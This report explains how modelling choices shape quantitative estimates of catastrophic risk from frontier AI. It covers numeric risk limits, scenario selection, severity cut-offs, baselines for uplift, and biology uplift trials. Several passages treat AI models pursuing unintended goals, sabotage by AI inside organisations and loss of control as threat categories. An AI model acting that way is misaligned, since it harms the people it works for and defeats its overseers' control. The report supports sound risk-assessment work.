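# Modelling choices in quantitative estimates of catastrophic risk from frontier AI

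## Numeric risk limits and the parts of a risk estimate

A numeric risk limit is a maximum, such as a yearly probability of catastrophe, that a risk estimate must stay below. Regulators use such limits in aviation, nuclear power and several other industries where accidents are rare and severe. Researchers have proposed them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, because people could misuse these models in a biological attack or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or developers could lose control of them.

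Analysts cannot measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so they have to estimate it. To do so, they decide which routes to disaster to include, what to compare the AI system with, whom to ask for probabilities and how much protection to expect from safeguards. Many of these decisions are modelling choices, meaning that competent analysts could defensibly make them in more than one way. Modelling choices can affect whether an estimate falls under a limit as much as the danger itself does.

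A limit on risk differs from the compute and capability thresholds common in AI policy. A compute threshold applies to the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A capability threshold applies to what a model can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reserve the term "risk threshold" for a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. One of their examples is that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider this the most principled kind of threshold and the hardest to check reliably.

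### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

The best-known nuclear risk figure in the United States is a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage, an accident in which a reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break down. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have about one such accident a century on average.

The figure is well known, but its legal force is limited. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said its safety goals were for generic use and "not to make specific licensing decisions", so under that policy a plant would not have lost its licence solely because its estimate exceeded the benchmark. Core damage also does not necessarily harm the public, because a containment building may hold in the radioactive material. NRC staff (1998) described the benchmark as subsidiary to the agency's quantitative health objectives, and in 2000 the commissioners declined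 to make preventing severe core damage a qualitative safety goal.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that any catastrophic failure condition in a large aircraft's systems be "extremely improbable", and that no single failure lead to one. Its advisory circular for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), equates "extremely improbable" with an average probability on the order of 1 in a billion per flight hour or less, which is the usual figure in aviation. "Catastrophic" here means two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts the figure to one event in 114,155 aircraft-years, assuming that an aircraft flies continuously all year.

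This limit is also less strict than it appears. It applies to each failure condition separately, so an aircraft with 100 possible catastrophic failures, each at the limit, would face a combined risk of about 1 in 10 million per flight hour. The FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the nominal figure as still "on the order of" it. The circular is guidance and is not legally binding. A calculation is generally not enough by itself, because the analysis is variable and uncertain, so the FAA expects manufacturers to justify their assumptions, data sources and methods.

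### Numeric limits for frontier AI in late 2026

As of December 2026, no frontier AI developer appears to have bound itself to a maximum probability of catastrophe, and the main AI laws do not set one. The EU's AI Act requires developers' measures to be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks, but gives no figure for how much risk is too much. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but does not limit how probable such a harm may be.

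The proposals have come mostly from researchers. Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to settle a release decision directly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the organisation SaferAI, describes how to produce estimates that a regulator or developer could compare with a limit. The essay *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* similarly proposes that each company state the risk it will accept as a product of probability and severity. The online compilation *upper bounds on tolerable risk* lists numeric limits from aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight and other fields.

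Some developers' policies do contain numeric limits, but these can be test scores rather than probabilities of harm. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, describes a policy with two such limits. The developer's model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. To convert either rate into a yearly probability of catastrophe, an analyst would still need to know who might misuse the model, how often they would try and what would happen if they succeeded.

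Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as voluntary. Its conclusions are verbal. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave these ratings:

| Threat | Rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models inside organisations | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
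| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" for misalignment in high-stakes situations, where a model acts on goals its developers did not intend. It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Without numbers, a reader cannot tell whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

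The steps of the argument are also stated in words. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who takes these phrases to mean 1% and 70% would put the chance that such misalignment exists and its harm would go unmitigated at 0.3%. Another reader, who takes them to mean 5% and 60%, would put it at 2%. These numbers are not Anthropic's, but both readings are reasonable.

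Outside review has not removed this difficulty, because a reviewer and a company can agree that a risk is "low" and still have different probabilities in mind. METR, an independent evaluator with access to extensive non-public data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were "low", though it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

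A risk rule can use words if someone has tied them to numbers, as the FAA did with "extremely improbable". Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and real-world losses do not change, analysts know that something needs fixing. A prediction that damage will increase "significantly" is compatible with almost any outcome.

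### The risk equation

Murray and colleagues treat risk as harm that arises from a sequence of events, and calculate it as a product of three terms:

**risk = frequency of attempts × probability of success × harm per success**

The frequency is how often someone starts the sequence, for example by beginning to plan an attack. In their cyberattack models it has two parts, the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year. The probability of success is the chance that every step the attacker needs goes right. The harm is the damage a completed attack causes, measured in deaths, money or some other unit.

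An AI system can increase any of these terms. More people may try, a larger share of them may succeed, or each success may do more damage. This increase is called uplift, and measuring it requires a baseline that describes the world without the system. In the SaferAI method, the baseline is a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI. Marginal risk is the risk with the system minus the risk in the baseline. Anthropic instead uses "marginal" for the risk its systems add beyond the risk from other developers' systems, so two marginal figures may not be comparable.

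Multiplying all three terms gives the expected loss, which is the average harm per year over many imagined repetitions of the year. Multiplying only the first two gives the expected number of successful attacks. When that number is small, it is almost the same as the probability of at least one success. If *N* independent attempts each succeed with probability *p*, the exact probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Two attempts at 0.6% each give 1.196%, compared with 1.2% from multiplication. With 300 attempts, the expected number of successes is 1.8, which cannot be a probability, and the probability of at least one success is about 84%.

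A technology can meet a limit on expected loss but exceed a limit on the probability of catastrophe, or the reverse. For example, a technology with a 1 in 500 yearly chance of killing 500,000 people and one with a 1 in 10 yearly chance of killing 10,000 both have an expected loss of 1,000 deaths a year, so any limit on expected loss either permits both or rules out both. If the limit is instead a 0.1% yearly chance of any event that kills at least 100,000 people, the first technology exceeds it by a factor of two. The second complies no matter how often its disasters happen, because each one kills only 10,000.

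Anyone who sets a limit on probability also has to define how much harm counts. Murray and colleagues include both in their results by reporting the probability that yearly damage will exceed a given sum. The FAA sets lower probability limits for more severe failures. The limit is on the order of 1 in 100,000 per flight hour for a "major" failure, which might cause passengers physical distress, and 1 in 10 million for a "hazardous" one, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people.

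The result of the equation is usually a range. Murray and colleagues collect a most likely value and a confidence interval for each term, then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each term from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. This produces a distribution of possible risks, so anyone setting a limit of 0.1% needs to specify whether it applies to the average of that distribution, its median, or a more cautious point near the top. The ranges for AI tend to be wide because there is little data on harm AI has caused, and much of the input has to come from expert judgement.

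### Researcher degrees of freedom

In 2011 the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn described the problem of defensible choices in their own field, calling it "researcher degrees of freedom". A psychologist has to decide when to stop recruiting participants, which unusual results to exclude, which outcome to report and which other variables to adjust for. Each decision often has several reasonable options, and choosing among them after seeing the data makes false alarms more likely. If a statistical test has a 5% rate of false alarms, ten independent versions of an analysis will produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. A researcher who publishes the version that "worked" may sincerely believe it was the right one all along. Risk analysts have similar latitude, and they know in advance which side of the limit their client would like to be on. Koessler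 and colleagues list the incentive to produce artificially low estimates among the arguments against risk thresholds. Other psychologists can repeat a doubtful experiment with new participants, but there is no comparable check for an estimate of a rare catastrophe.

### A running example

In the invented example below, a developer must keep the marginal risk of catastrophe from its models below 0.1% per year. The figures are round numbers, not estimates of any real risk. An "attempt" is one try at causing a catastrophe, and AI changes only the chance that an attempt succeeds.

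| Quantity | Value | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 0.1% per year | Given |
| Attempts | 2 per year | Given |
| Success per attempt without AI | 0.1% | Given |
| Success per attempt with the developer's models | 0.6% | Given |
| Baseline risk | 0.2% per year | 2 × 0.1% |
| Risk with the models, before safeguards | 1.2% per year | 2 × 0.6% |
| Marginal risk, before safeguards | 1.0% per year | 1.2% − 0.2% |
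| Safeguard credit | 80% | Given |
| **Marginal risk, after safeguards** | **0.2% per year** | 1.0% × 20% |

The safeguard credit is the share of the marginal risk that the analyst assumes the developer's protections remove, for instance by blocking dangerous requests. Harm does not appear in the table because every success counts as a catastrophe by definition. Plain multiplication is accurate enough here because the exact formula also gives a marginal risk of 1.0%, to one decimal place.

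The developer's estimate is twice the limit, so the developer fails. The baseline risk is also 0.2%, so no developer could meet a 0.1% limit on total risk, because the world would exceed it even without AI. The limit's wording also matters, because an estimate of 0.2% could pass as "on the order of" 0.1% under the FAA's allowance of a factor of three.

Since the estimate is a product, halving any one factor would halve the result and bring it down to the limit. Later sections change one choice at a time and keep the table's figures for the rest.

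## Deciding which scenarios to count

Analysts cannot estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe in general, so they split it into scenarios. A scenario is a defined sequence of events that leads from the behaviour of an actor or a model to a harm. For example, a criminal group might use AI to break into a water utility and shut it down. Analysts apply the risk equation to each scenario and add up the results.

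An analyst who leaves out a scenario is in effect setting its risk to zero. Since no scenario's risk can be negative, the omission can never raise the total. The same is true of marginal risk, unless AI makes the omitted scenario less likely, for instance by helping defenders more than attackers. The total can also be too high if two scenarios overlap and the analyst counts the same attack twice.

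In the running example, lone actors make 1.2 of the 2 yearly attempts and organised groups make the other 0.8. Each attempt adds 0.5 percentage points of marginal risk before safeguards and 0.1 points after them.

| Scenarios counted | Attempts per year | Marginal risk after safeguards | Below the 0.1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actors and organised groups | 2.0 | 0.20% | No |
| Lone actors only | 1.2 | 0.12% | No |
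| Organised groups only | 0.8 | 0.08% | Yes |

Leaving out the organised groups lowers the estimate from twice the threshold to a fifth above it, so the developer still fails, whereas it passes if the lone actors are left out instead. An analyst could defend leaving out organised groups by arguing that they have their own experts and gain little from AI, or leaving out lone actors by arguing that they rarely carry out what they plan. The example assumes that both kinds of actor have the same chance of success. If organised groups succeeded more often, leaving them out would lower the estimate by more than 40%.

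### SaferAI's nine cyberattack scenarios

SaferAI has published its reasoning about which cyberattacks to model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes each attack by its actor, target and type.

They classify actors on a five-level scale of operational capacity, from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states). They take targets from official US and British lists of critical sectors and sort these into four groups: businesses with money or valuable data, targets of interest to foreign states, infrastructure that depends on industrial control systems, and logistics. For attack types, they start from seven categories found in real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, including phishing, malware and denial of service. A category such as phishing is only one step in an attack, so they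 worked with cybersecurity experts to define complete attacks, such as ransomware or the sabotage of industrial equipment.

In their companion paper on method, Murray and colleagues put the number of possible combinations at 560. Multiplying five actor levels by the 16 sectors on the US list and seven attack categories would give that figure. Using the four target groups instead of the 16 sectors would give 140.

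The researchers then narrowed the list with four rules. They favoured attacks that have been common in the past, removed unrealistic ones, kept only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, and removed near-duplicates. Nine scenarios remained:

| Actor | Target | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Businesses with money or data | Phishing |
| OC2 | Businesses with money or data | Data breach; theft of access to company networks |
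| OC3 | Businesses with money or data | Denial of service; ransomware against small companies; ransomware against large companies |
| OC4 | Infrastructure with industrial control systems | Sabotage of a small facility; sabotage of a large facility |
| OC5 | Targets of interest to foreign states | Espionage |

The nine scenarios cover only five of the 20 possible pairings of five actor levels with four target groups. No scenario involves the logistics group, which includes transport and the emergency services. The most capable states appear only in espionage scenarios, although they could presumably do more damage to a power grid than the less capable attackers in the two sabotage scenarios. These gaps matter more for a limit on catastrophic risk than the omission of one type of phishing would.

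SaferAI meant the nine scenarios to be a representative sample, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. Such a sample can show where AI helps attackers most, but adding up the nine results and comparing the sum with a limit would treat the sample as a complete list.

The discarded combinations could also matter together, even if each adds little risk. If each of the other 551 had a yearly risk of 1 in 500,000, they would add up to 0.11%, enough to exceed a 0.1% limit. Many of them are far-fetched and probably carry much less risk than that, but an analyst who discards them is relying on that judgement.

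### Testing the four rules

Choosing scenarios by how common they have been is the easiest rule to defend. For example, records show how often ransomware hits companies and what it costs them, so analysts have data for a baseline that outsiders can check.

A catastrophe with a yearly probability of 0.1% has a 97% chance of not happening in 30 years. An analyst who counted only scenarios that have happened before would therefore leave out most of the scenarios that a 0.1% limit is meant to control.

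Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on the risk of such attacks. The bound is loose, because a catastrophe with a yearly probability of 9.5% would still have a 1 in 20 chance of not occurring in 30 years. It also reflects a period before AI could help attackers much. The method paper partly makes up for this with a novelty criterion, which favours attacks that AI might make possible for the first time, such as much larger attacks on electrical grids or banks. The cyber report's four rules do not include novelty, although the report does include sabotage of infrastructure.

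The realism rule excludes combinations such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. Without AI, that is reasonable, because amateurs generally lack the skill. But whether AI gives them that skill is among the questions a model of AI risk should help answer, and an analyst who excludes the combination at the start cannot test it. SaferAI pairs scenarios to test a related question, whether AI lets attackers take on better-defended targets. In one pair, the same OC3 attackers target small and large companies, and in the other, the same OC4 attackers target small and large facilities. Neither pair shows what happens when an amateur gains a professional's abilities.

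Screening for expected uplift makes sense when the limit applies to marginal risk, since a scenario in which AI makes no difference adds nothing to that risk. But analysts have to guess the uplift before they estimate it. Murray and colleagues expected uplift in all nine of their scenarios, then estimated that the best AI systems at the time provided it in seven. They found the two errors because they had modelled those scenarios. If they had discarded a scenario because they wrongly expected no uplift, their results would not have revealed the mistake. AI also improves, so a scenario that an analyst rightly discarded one year may belong in the model the next.

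Removing duplicates prevents double counting, but similar scenarios are not always duplicates. Suppose four kinds of ransomware attack differ only in how the attacker gets in, and each happens equally often. An analyst can model one of them in detail and use it to represent all four, provided that the analyst counts the attempts of all four. Counting only the attempts of the modelled kind would leave three-quarters of the risk out of the estimate. A reviewer can check whether the attempts from each merged scenario were counted.

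### How much harm counts as catastrophic

Every successful attack in the running example counts as a catastrophe, but a real estimate needs a severity cut-off, and published definitions differ widely. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives examples of catastrophe that include several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order.

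Anthropic uses more than one definition of catastrophic risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the term what the company calls its plain meaning, which covers the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. For novel chemical and biological weapons, the policy refers to consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. The company deals with SB 53's thresholds in separate compliance documents. However, its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments, recommends a definition in line with SB 53.

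The effect of a death-toll cut-off on the estimate depends on how quickly events become rarer as they get deadlier. Suppose that events with a hundred times as many deaths are ten times rarer. Raising the cut-off from 50 deaths to 5 million would then make qualifying events about 300 times rarer and reduce an estimate of 0.2% to less than 0.001%, with no change in the technology or its safeguards.

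A high cut-off focuses the analysis on harms from which societies might not recover. A low cut-off gives analysts more past events to learn from, but it may make a 0.1% limit very hard to meet, because smaller disasters are more common. A reviewer should therefore check that the estimate and the limit use the same cut-off.

SB 53 also requires the harm to come from a "single incident". A thousand cyberattacks that each caused $2 million in damage would cost $2 billion in total, but none would be catastrophic under SB 53 if each counted as a separate incident. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up expected yearly damage in dollars, with no cut-off. They acknowledge that cyberattacks can also kill people, but measure only economic damage for simplicity.

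### How narrowly to define a scenario

Each detail in a scenario excludes some of the ways the harm could happen. "A group uses AI to make a biological weapon" covers more cases than "a group without a specialist uses AI to design a new biological weapon from start to finish". The narrower version is easier to test but less likely, so an estimate based on it will be lower.

Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of an Anthropic system card from April, the earlier threshold applied to models that could "significantly help" people make weapons potentially far more damaging than COVID-19. Under the new wording, a model must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier. The model would have to enable a well-resourced team to design and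 deploy a weapon from start to finish without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need.

The revision requires a model to do more to meet the threshold, but lowers the required destructiveness of the weapons to that of COVID-19. Anthropic said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern".

The change mattered soon afterwards, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June. The company concluded that the model did not cross the novel-weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) drew attention to the gap between giving significant help and meeting the new threshold. The old wording might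 have covered Mythos 5, but only if the weapons in question could have done far more damage than COVID-19.

The new wording makes sense if a shortage of specialists stops most groups, because a model that replaces a specialist is then more dangerous than one that saves a specialist time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted this as a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that path. Groups that already have a specialist, for example, might still work faster or fail less often with AI. If half of the organised groups in the running example had a specialist, a scenario limited to the other half would miss 0.4 attempts a year and lower the estimate from 0.2% to 0.16%.

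The August Risk Report similarly limits its misalignment threat model to intentional harm by AI systems, through eight specific pathways, and excludes careless code and honest mistakes. Mowshowitz objected that a recent series of failures at OpenAI, which led to a hack of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, had mostly caused incidental harm, including damage to OpenAI's own training process. If a system can cause a catastrophe by mistake, an estimate will omit that risk unless it includes a separate scenario for it.

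### Leaving out a whole domain

An analyst can also remove many scenarios at once by leaving out an entire kind of risk. Anthropic's August report covers misalignment, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons, a list that the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes is not exhaustive. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports finding no chapter, rating or threshold for offensive cyber operations, even though cybersecurity incidents drove much of what had changed since February. Anthropic's February report had no chapter on the subject either.

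One reason to leave out cyberattacks is that they might not be catastrophic enough on their own. Mowshowitz understood that argument but still found the omission odd. The strength of the argument depends on how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe. A cyberattack that did $2 billion in property damage could count as one under SB 53, but would fall far short of destabilising global systems.

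Anthropic's own policy proposals also count against the omission. Its June framework names offensive cyber operations as one of four risks that governments should require developers to assess, because the potential harm is "severe, difficult to reverse, and plausibly enabled" by frontier AI in the near term. Developers would have to publish an assessment of the remaining risk in each category after safeguards. In August, according to Axios, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

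Anthropic monitors cyber misuse, and its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) contains case studies of malicious operations that the company disrupted, including cyber operations. These case studies are useful evidence of what attackers attempt, but they are not an estimate of catastrophic risk.

Other lists differ too. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. Chin covers six catastrophic risks, some of which are not on any of the other lists.

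| Domain | Anthropic's August report | Anthropic's June proposals | EU code of practice | Chin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offensive cyber operations | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated research and development | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes | No |
| Environmental and geopolitical risks | No | No | No | Yes |

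A developer could reasonably publish an estimate for a single domain, as long as the risk limit it is compared with applies to the same domain. The problem comes when someone compares an estimate that covers three domains with a limit on catastrophic risk from AI as a whole.

### Searching for hazards more widely

SaferAI starts with known kinds of attack and narrows the list. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with the AI system and looks for the harms it could cause. The four main categories in its taxonomy are what the system can do, what it knows, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society or the natural world it could affect. Assessors work from these categories down to specific hazards, adding their own where the prepared examples do not fit the system.

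In bottleneck analysis, one of their techniques, an assessor picks a single feature of the system and considers what would become possible if that feature reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. The assessor might do this first for the system's ability to plan and then for its knowledge of biology. Another technique is to consider harms from a system that is good at something dangerous separately from harms from one that fails at something important. The second group would include the honest mistakes that Anthropic's misalignment threat model leaves out.

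Wisakanto and colleagues argue that current methods are often too narrow. They say that companies' safety policies rely on narrow threat models, and that developers who write a structured argument that a system is safe may define the context so conveniently that it excludes some risks. They consider it impossible to list every hazard and do not claim to do so. They put breadth ahead of depth because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

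This breadth makes the result harder to compare with a numeric limit. The framework uses probability bands that span orders of magnitude, and a band from 0.1% to 1% cannot show whether a developer's risk is just above a 0.1% limit or ten times that limit. The taxonomy also allows categories to overlap, which helps assessors notice hazards but could lead them to count the same risk twice in a total. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but "potentially overwhelming".

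Chin offers a simpler check for missing scenarios. The paper classifies risks along seven dimensions, including whether the harm is intentional, whether it comes from one AI system or several interacting, and whether it follows directly or as a later consequence. It also traces an example pathway for each of its six risks. In the one for gradual loss of control, AI displaces people from paid work until they can no longer afford basic needs, with no attacker or single decisive event. All nine of SaferAI's scenarios involve a deliberate attack, as expected in a study of cyber misuse. The same pattern in an estimate of all catastrophic AI risk would suggest that accidents and slower processes were missing.

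Chin's pathways would not be enough for a numeric estimate, because Chin assigns no probabilities and says the pathways do not cover a significant share of the ways each risk could unfold. The pathway for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction.

An analyst could combine these approaches by searching widely first, then modelling in detail any scenario that might account for a noticeable part of the risk limit. They could set one upper bound on the combined risk from the remaining scenarios, rather than counting each as zero, and add a separate allowance for threats nobody thought of. Publishing the discarded scenarios, with the reason for each decision, would let a reviewer see which exclusions rested on evidence and whether any were made after the first estimate had exceeded the limit.

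## Choosing the baseline against which uplift is measured

Once analysts have chosen their scenarios, they have to choose the baseline for measuring marginal risk. The world without a given AI system could take several forms, because attackers who lacked one AI model could often use another. The main candidates answer different questions:

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | How much has AI raised the risk in total? |
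| The tools of a fixed past year | How much has the risk grown since that year? |
| The developer's previous model | What does this release change? |
| Everything competitors already offer | Would the world be safer if the developer withheld this model? |

### The case for each baseline

Measuring uplift against a baseline with no AI captures all the risk that AI adds, regardless of how many companies contributed to it or how gradually it arrived. This is arguably the figure that matters most to the public, because people who might die in an attack have little reason to care which model helped the attacker. Developers also cannot change this baseline by releasing products. But a world without AI no longer exists. Search engines now show AI summaries with their results, and researchers who want to observe people working without AI have to block it.

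Using a fixed past year as the baseline avoids that difficulty. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has used 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Analysts can look up which attacks took place in 2021 and which tools existed, whereas they have to imagine 2026 without AI. But other things besides AI have changed since 2021. If laboratory equipment has become cheaper or easier to use, for example, an analyst who does not separate that effect from AI's will overestimate the risk from AI.

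For a company deciding whether to replace a model, the natural baseline is the model it already has. The company can run both models through the same tests with the same safeguards, and does not have to guess what rivals offer or what the past was like. It may also have months of records showing how people tried to misuse the older model.

The argument for using competitors' models as the baseline is that withholding a model deprives legitimate users of its benefits but does little to stop attackers if they can get an equally useful one elsewhere. The argument is most convincing for open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies this baseline to Beam, the company's first open-weight model, and judges its contribution to biological-weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline".

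Beam's apparent uplift on one of the company's tests depends heavily on the baseline. Beam correctly answered 61% of questions about practical laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, 30 points above the reference score of 31% for human experts. But the next-best of the 13 open models scored 60.7%, so against that baseline Beam added almost nothing to what was already available.

The competitor baseline can also leave some risk out of every company's estimate. If three companies release equally capable models in the same month, each can truthfully report that its model adds no risk because the other two would still be available, even though the three releases together have raised the risk.

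In the running example, the original estimate used a baseline with no AI, in which 0.1% of attempts succeed. Suppose existing models already raise this to 0.4%. If the developer's models raise it to 0.6%, they add 0.2 percentage points over existing models, instead of 0.5 over no AI.

| Baseline | Success per attempt in the baseline | Marginal risk before safeguards | Marginal risk after safeguards | Below the 0.1% limit? |
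|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1% | 2 × 0.5% = 1.0% | 0.20% | No |
| Existing models | 0.4% | 2 × 0.2% = 0.4% | 0.08% | Yes |

The developer now passes, although its models, its safeguards and the number of attempts are the same as before.

The lower estimate assumes that attackers stopped by the developer's safeguards will turn to a rival's existing model and succeed 0.4% of the time. If the rivals' safeguards reduce that figure to 0.2%, the estimate rises to 0.16% and the developer fails again. A reviewer should therefore check that the analyst tested rival models as attackers would find them, with any working safeguards on.

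### Righetti's model of lone-actor bioterrorism

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates how future AI systems might affect the risk of a lone actor or very small group causing an epidemic. He wrote the paper for GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy. He divides potential attackers into people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM graduates), and everyone else.

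For each group, Righetti multiplies the number of people who could afford to try by the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory. He then multiplies by the share of those who would also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the police, and by the share who would try in a given year.

| Input | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
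| Laboratory success, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Laboratory success, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Success outside the laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, baseline | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try each year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

Adding up the groups gives the yearly chance of an attack. Righetti assumes that 20% of attacks would become epidemics, with at least 10,000 deaths each and about 2.5 million on average.

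The AI scenario starts from a hypothetical trial in which 11% of STEM graduates can do the laboratory work within three months with AI, compared with 1% without it. In this scenario, AI can also help them write an attack plan that expert judges rate as satisfactory. Righetti assumes no safeguards because he wants to show what safeguards would be worth.

| Result | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
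| People able to make a virus and overcome other obstacles | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly probability of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

Righetti rounds the second probability to 1.0%. The difference is 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion. The published figures do not multiply exactly (0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750, not 2,000), presumably because they are medians from his simulations.

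The 10-point rise explains only part of the increase. Righetti also doubled the PhDs' laboratory success rate and raised the "others" group's rate tenfold. He doubled the share of people without PhDs who would try, because a better chance of success might tempt more of them. If he had changed only the STEM graduates' success rate, his central values would give a yearly probability of roughly 0.5%.

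The uncertainty is large even before the model includes AI. The 90% range for the baseline probability runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, so its top is above the central estimate with AI. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) also gave estimates. Their median probability rose from 0.1% a year without AI to 0.6% with it, and their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

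Righetti's baseline is a world in which AI has not yet crossed these thresholds. Suppose that competitors' models later raise the yearly probability to 0.9%, and a new model then raises it to 1.05%. Measured against those competitors, the new model adds 0.15 percentage points, or about 2,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000. If competitors had already reached 1.05%, the new model would add no risk. The total risk to the public would be 1.05% a year in each case.

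### Human uplift trials in biology

When Righetti published his model, he knew of no public study that had tested how well non-experts performed such laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which Righetti co-wrote, reported a large trial. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. They chose 77 participants at random to have access to the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked, including AI summaries in search results.

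Four members of the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. With so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A rise of 10 percentage points from 6.6% would have multiplied the odds by about 2.8, so the trial is evidence against a rise of that size but does not rule it out.

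*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on tasks done at a computer. Its 57 novices worked on eight sets of problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI got over 17% right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is the odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4.

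AI companies have run trials in which people write plans or protocols. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies, gives ratios for two Anthropic models from 2025, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic ran two more trials for Mythos Preview in 2026. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of that model's evaluations, gives results for the trial on virology protocols. Reflection AI compared Beam with Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model, by giving 20 people without a science education five hours to write a plan.

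| Trial | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Internet only | Completing core laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | Internet only | Accuracy on computer tasks | Over 17% with AI, about 5% without |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Control group | Uplift ratio | 2.53 for Opus 4, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 |
| Mythos Preview | Control group | Average protocol score | Up to 0.68 with the model, 0.27 without |
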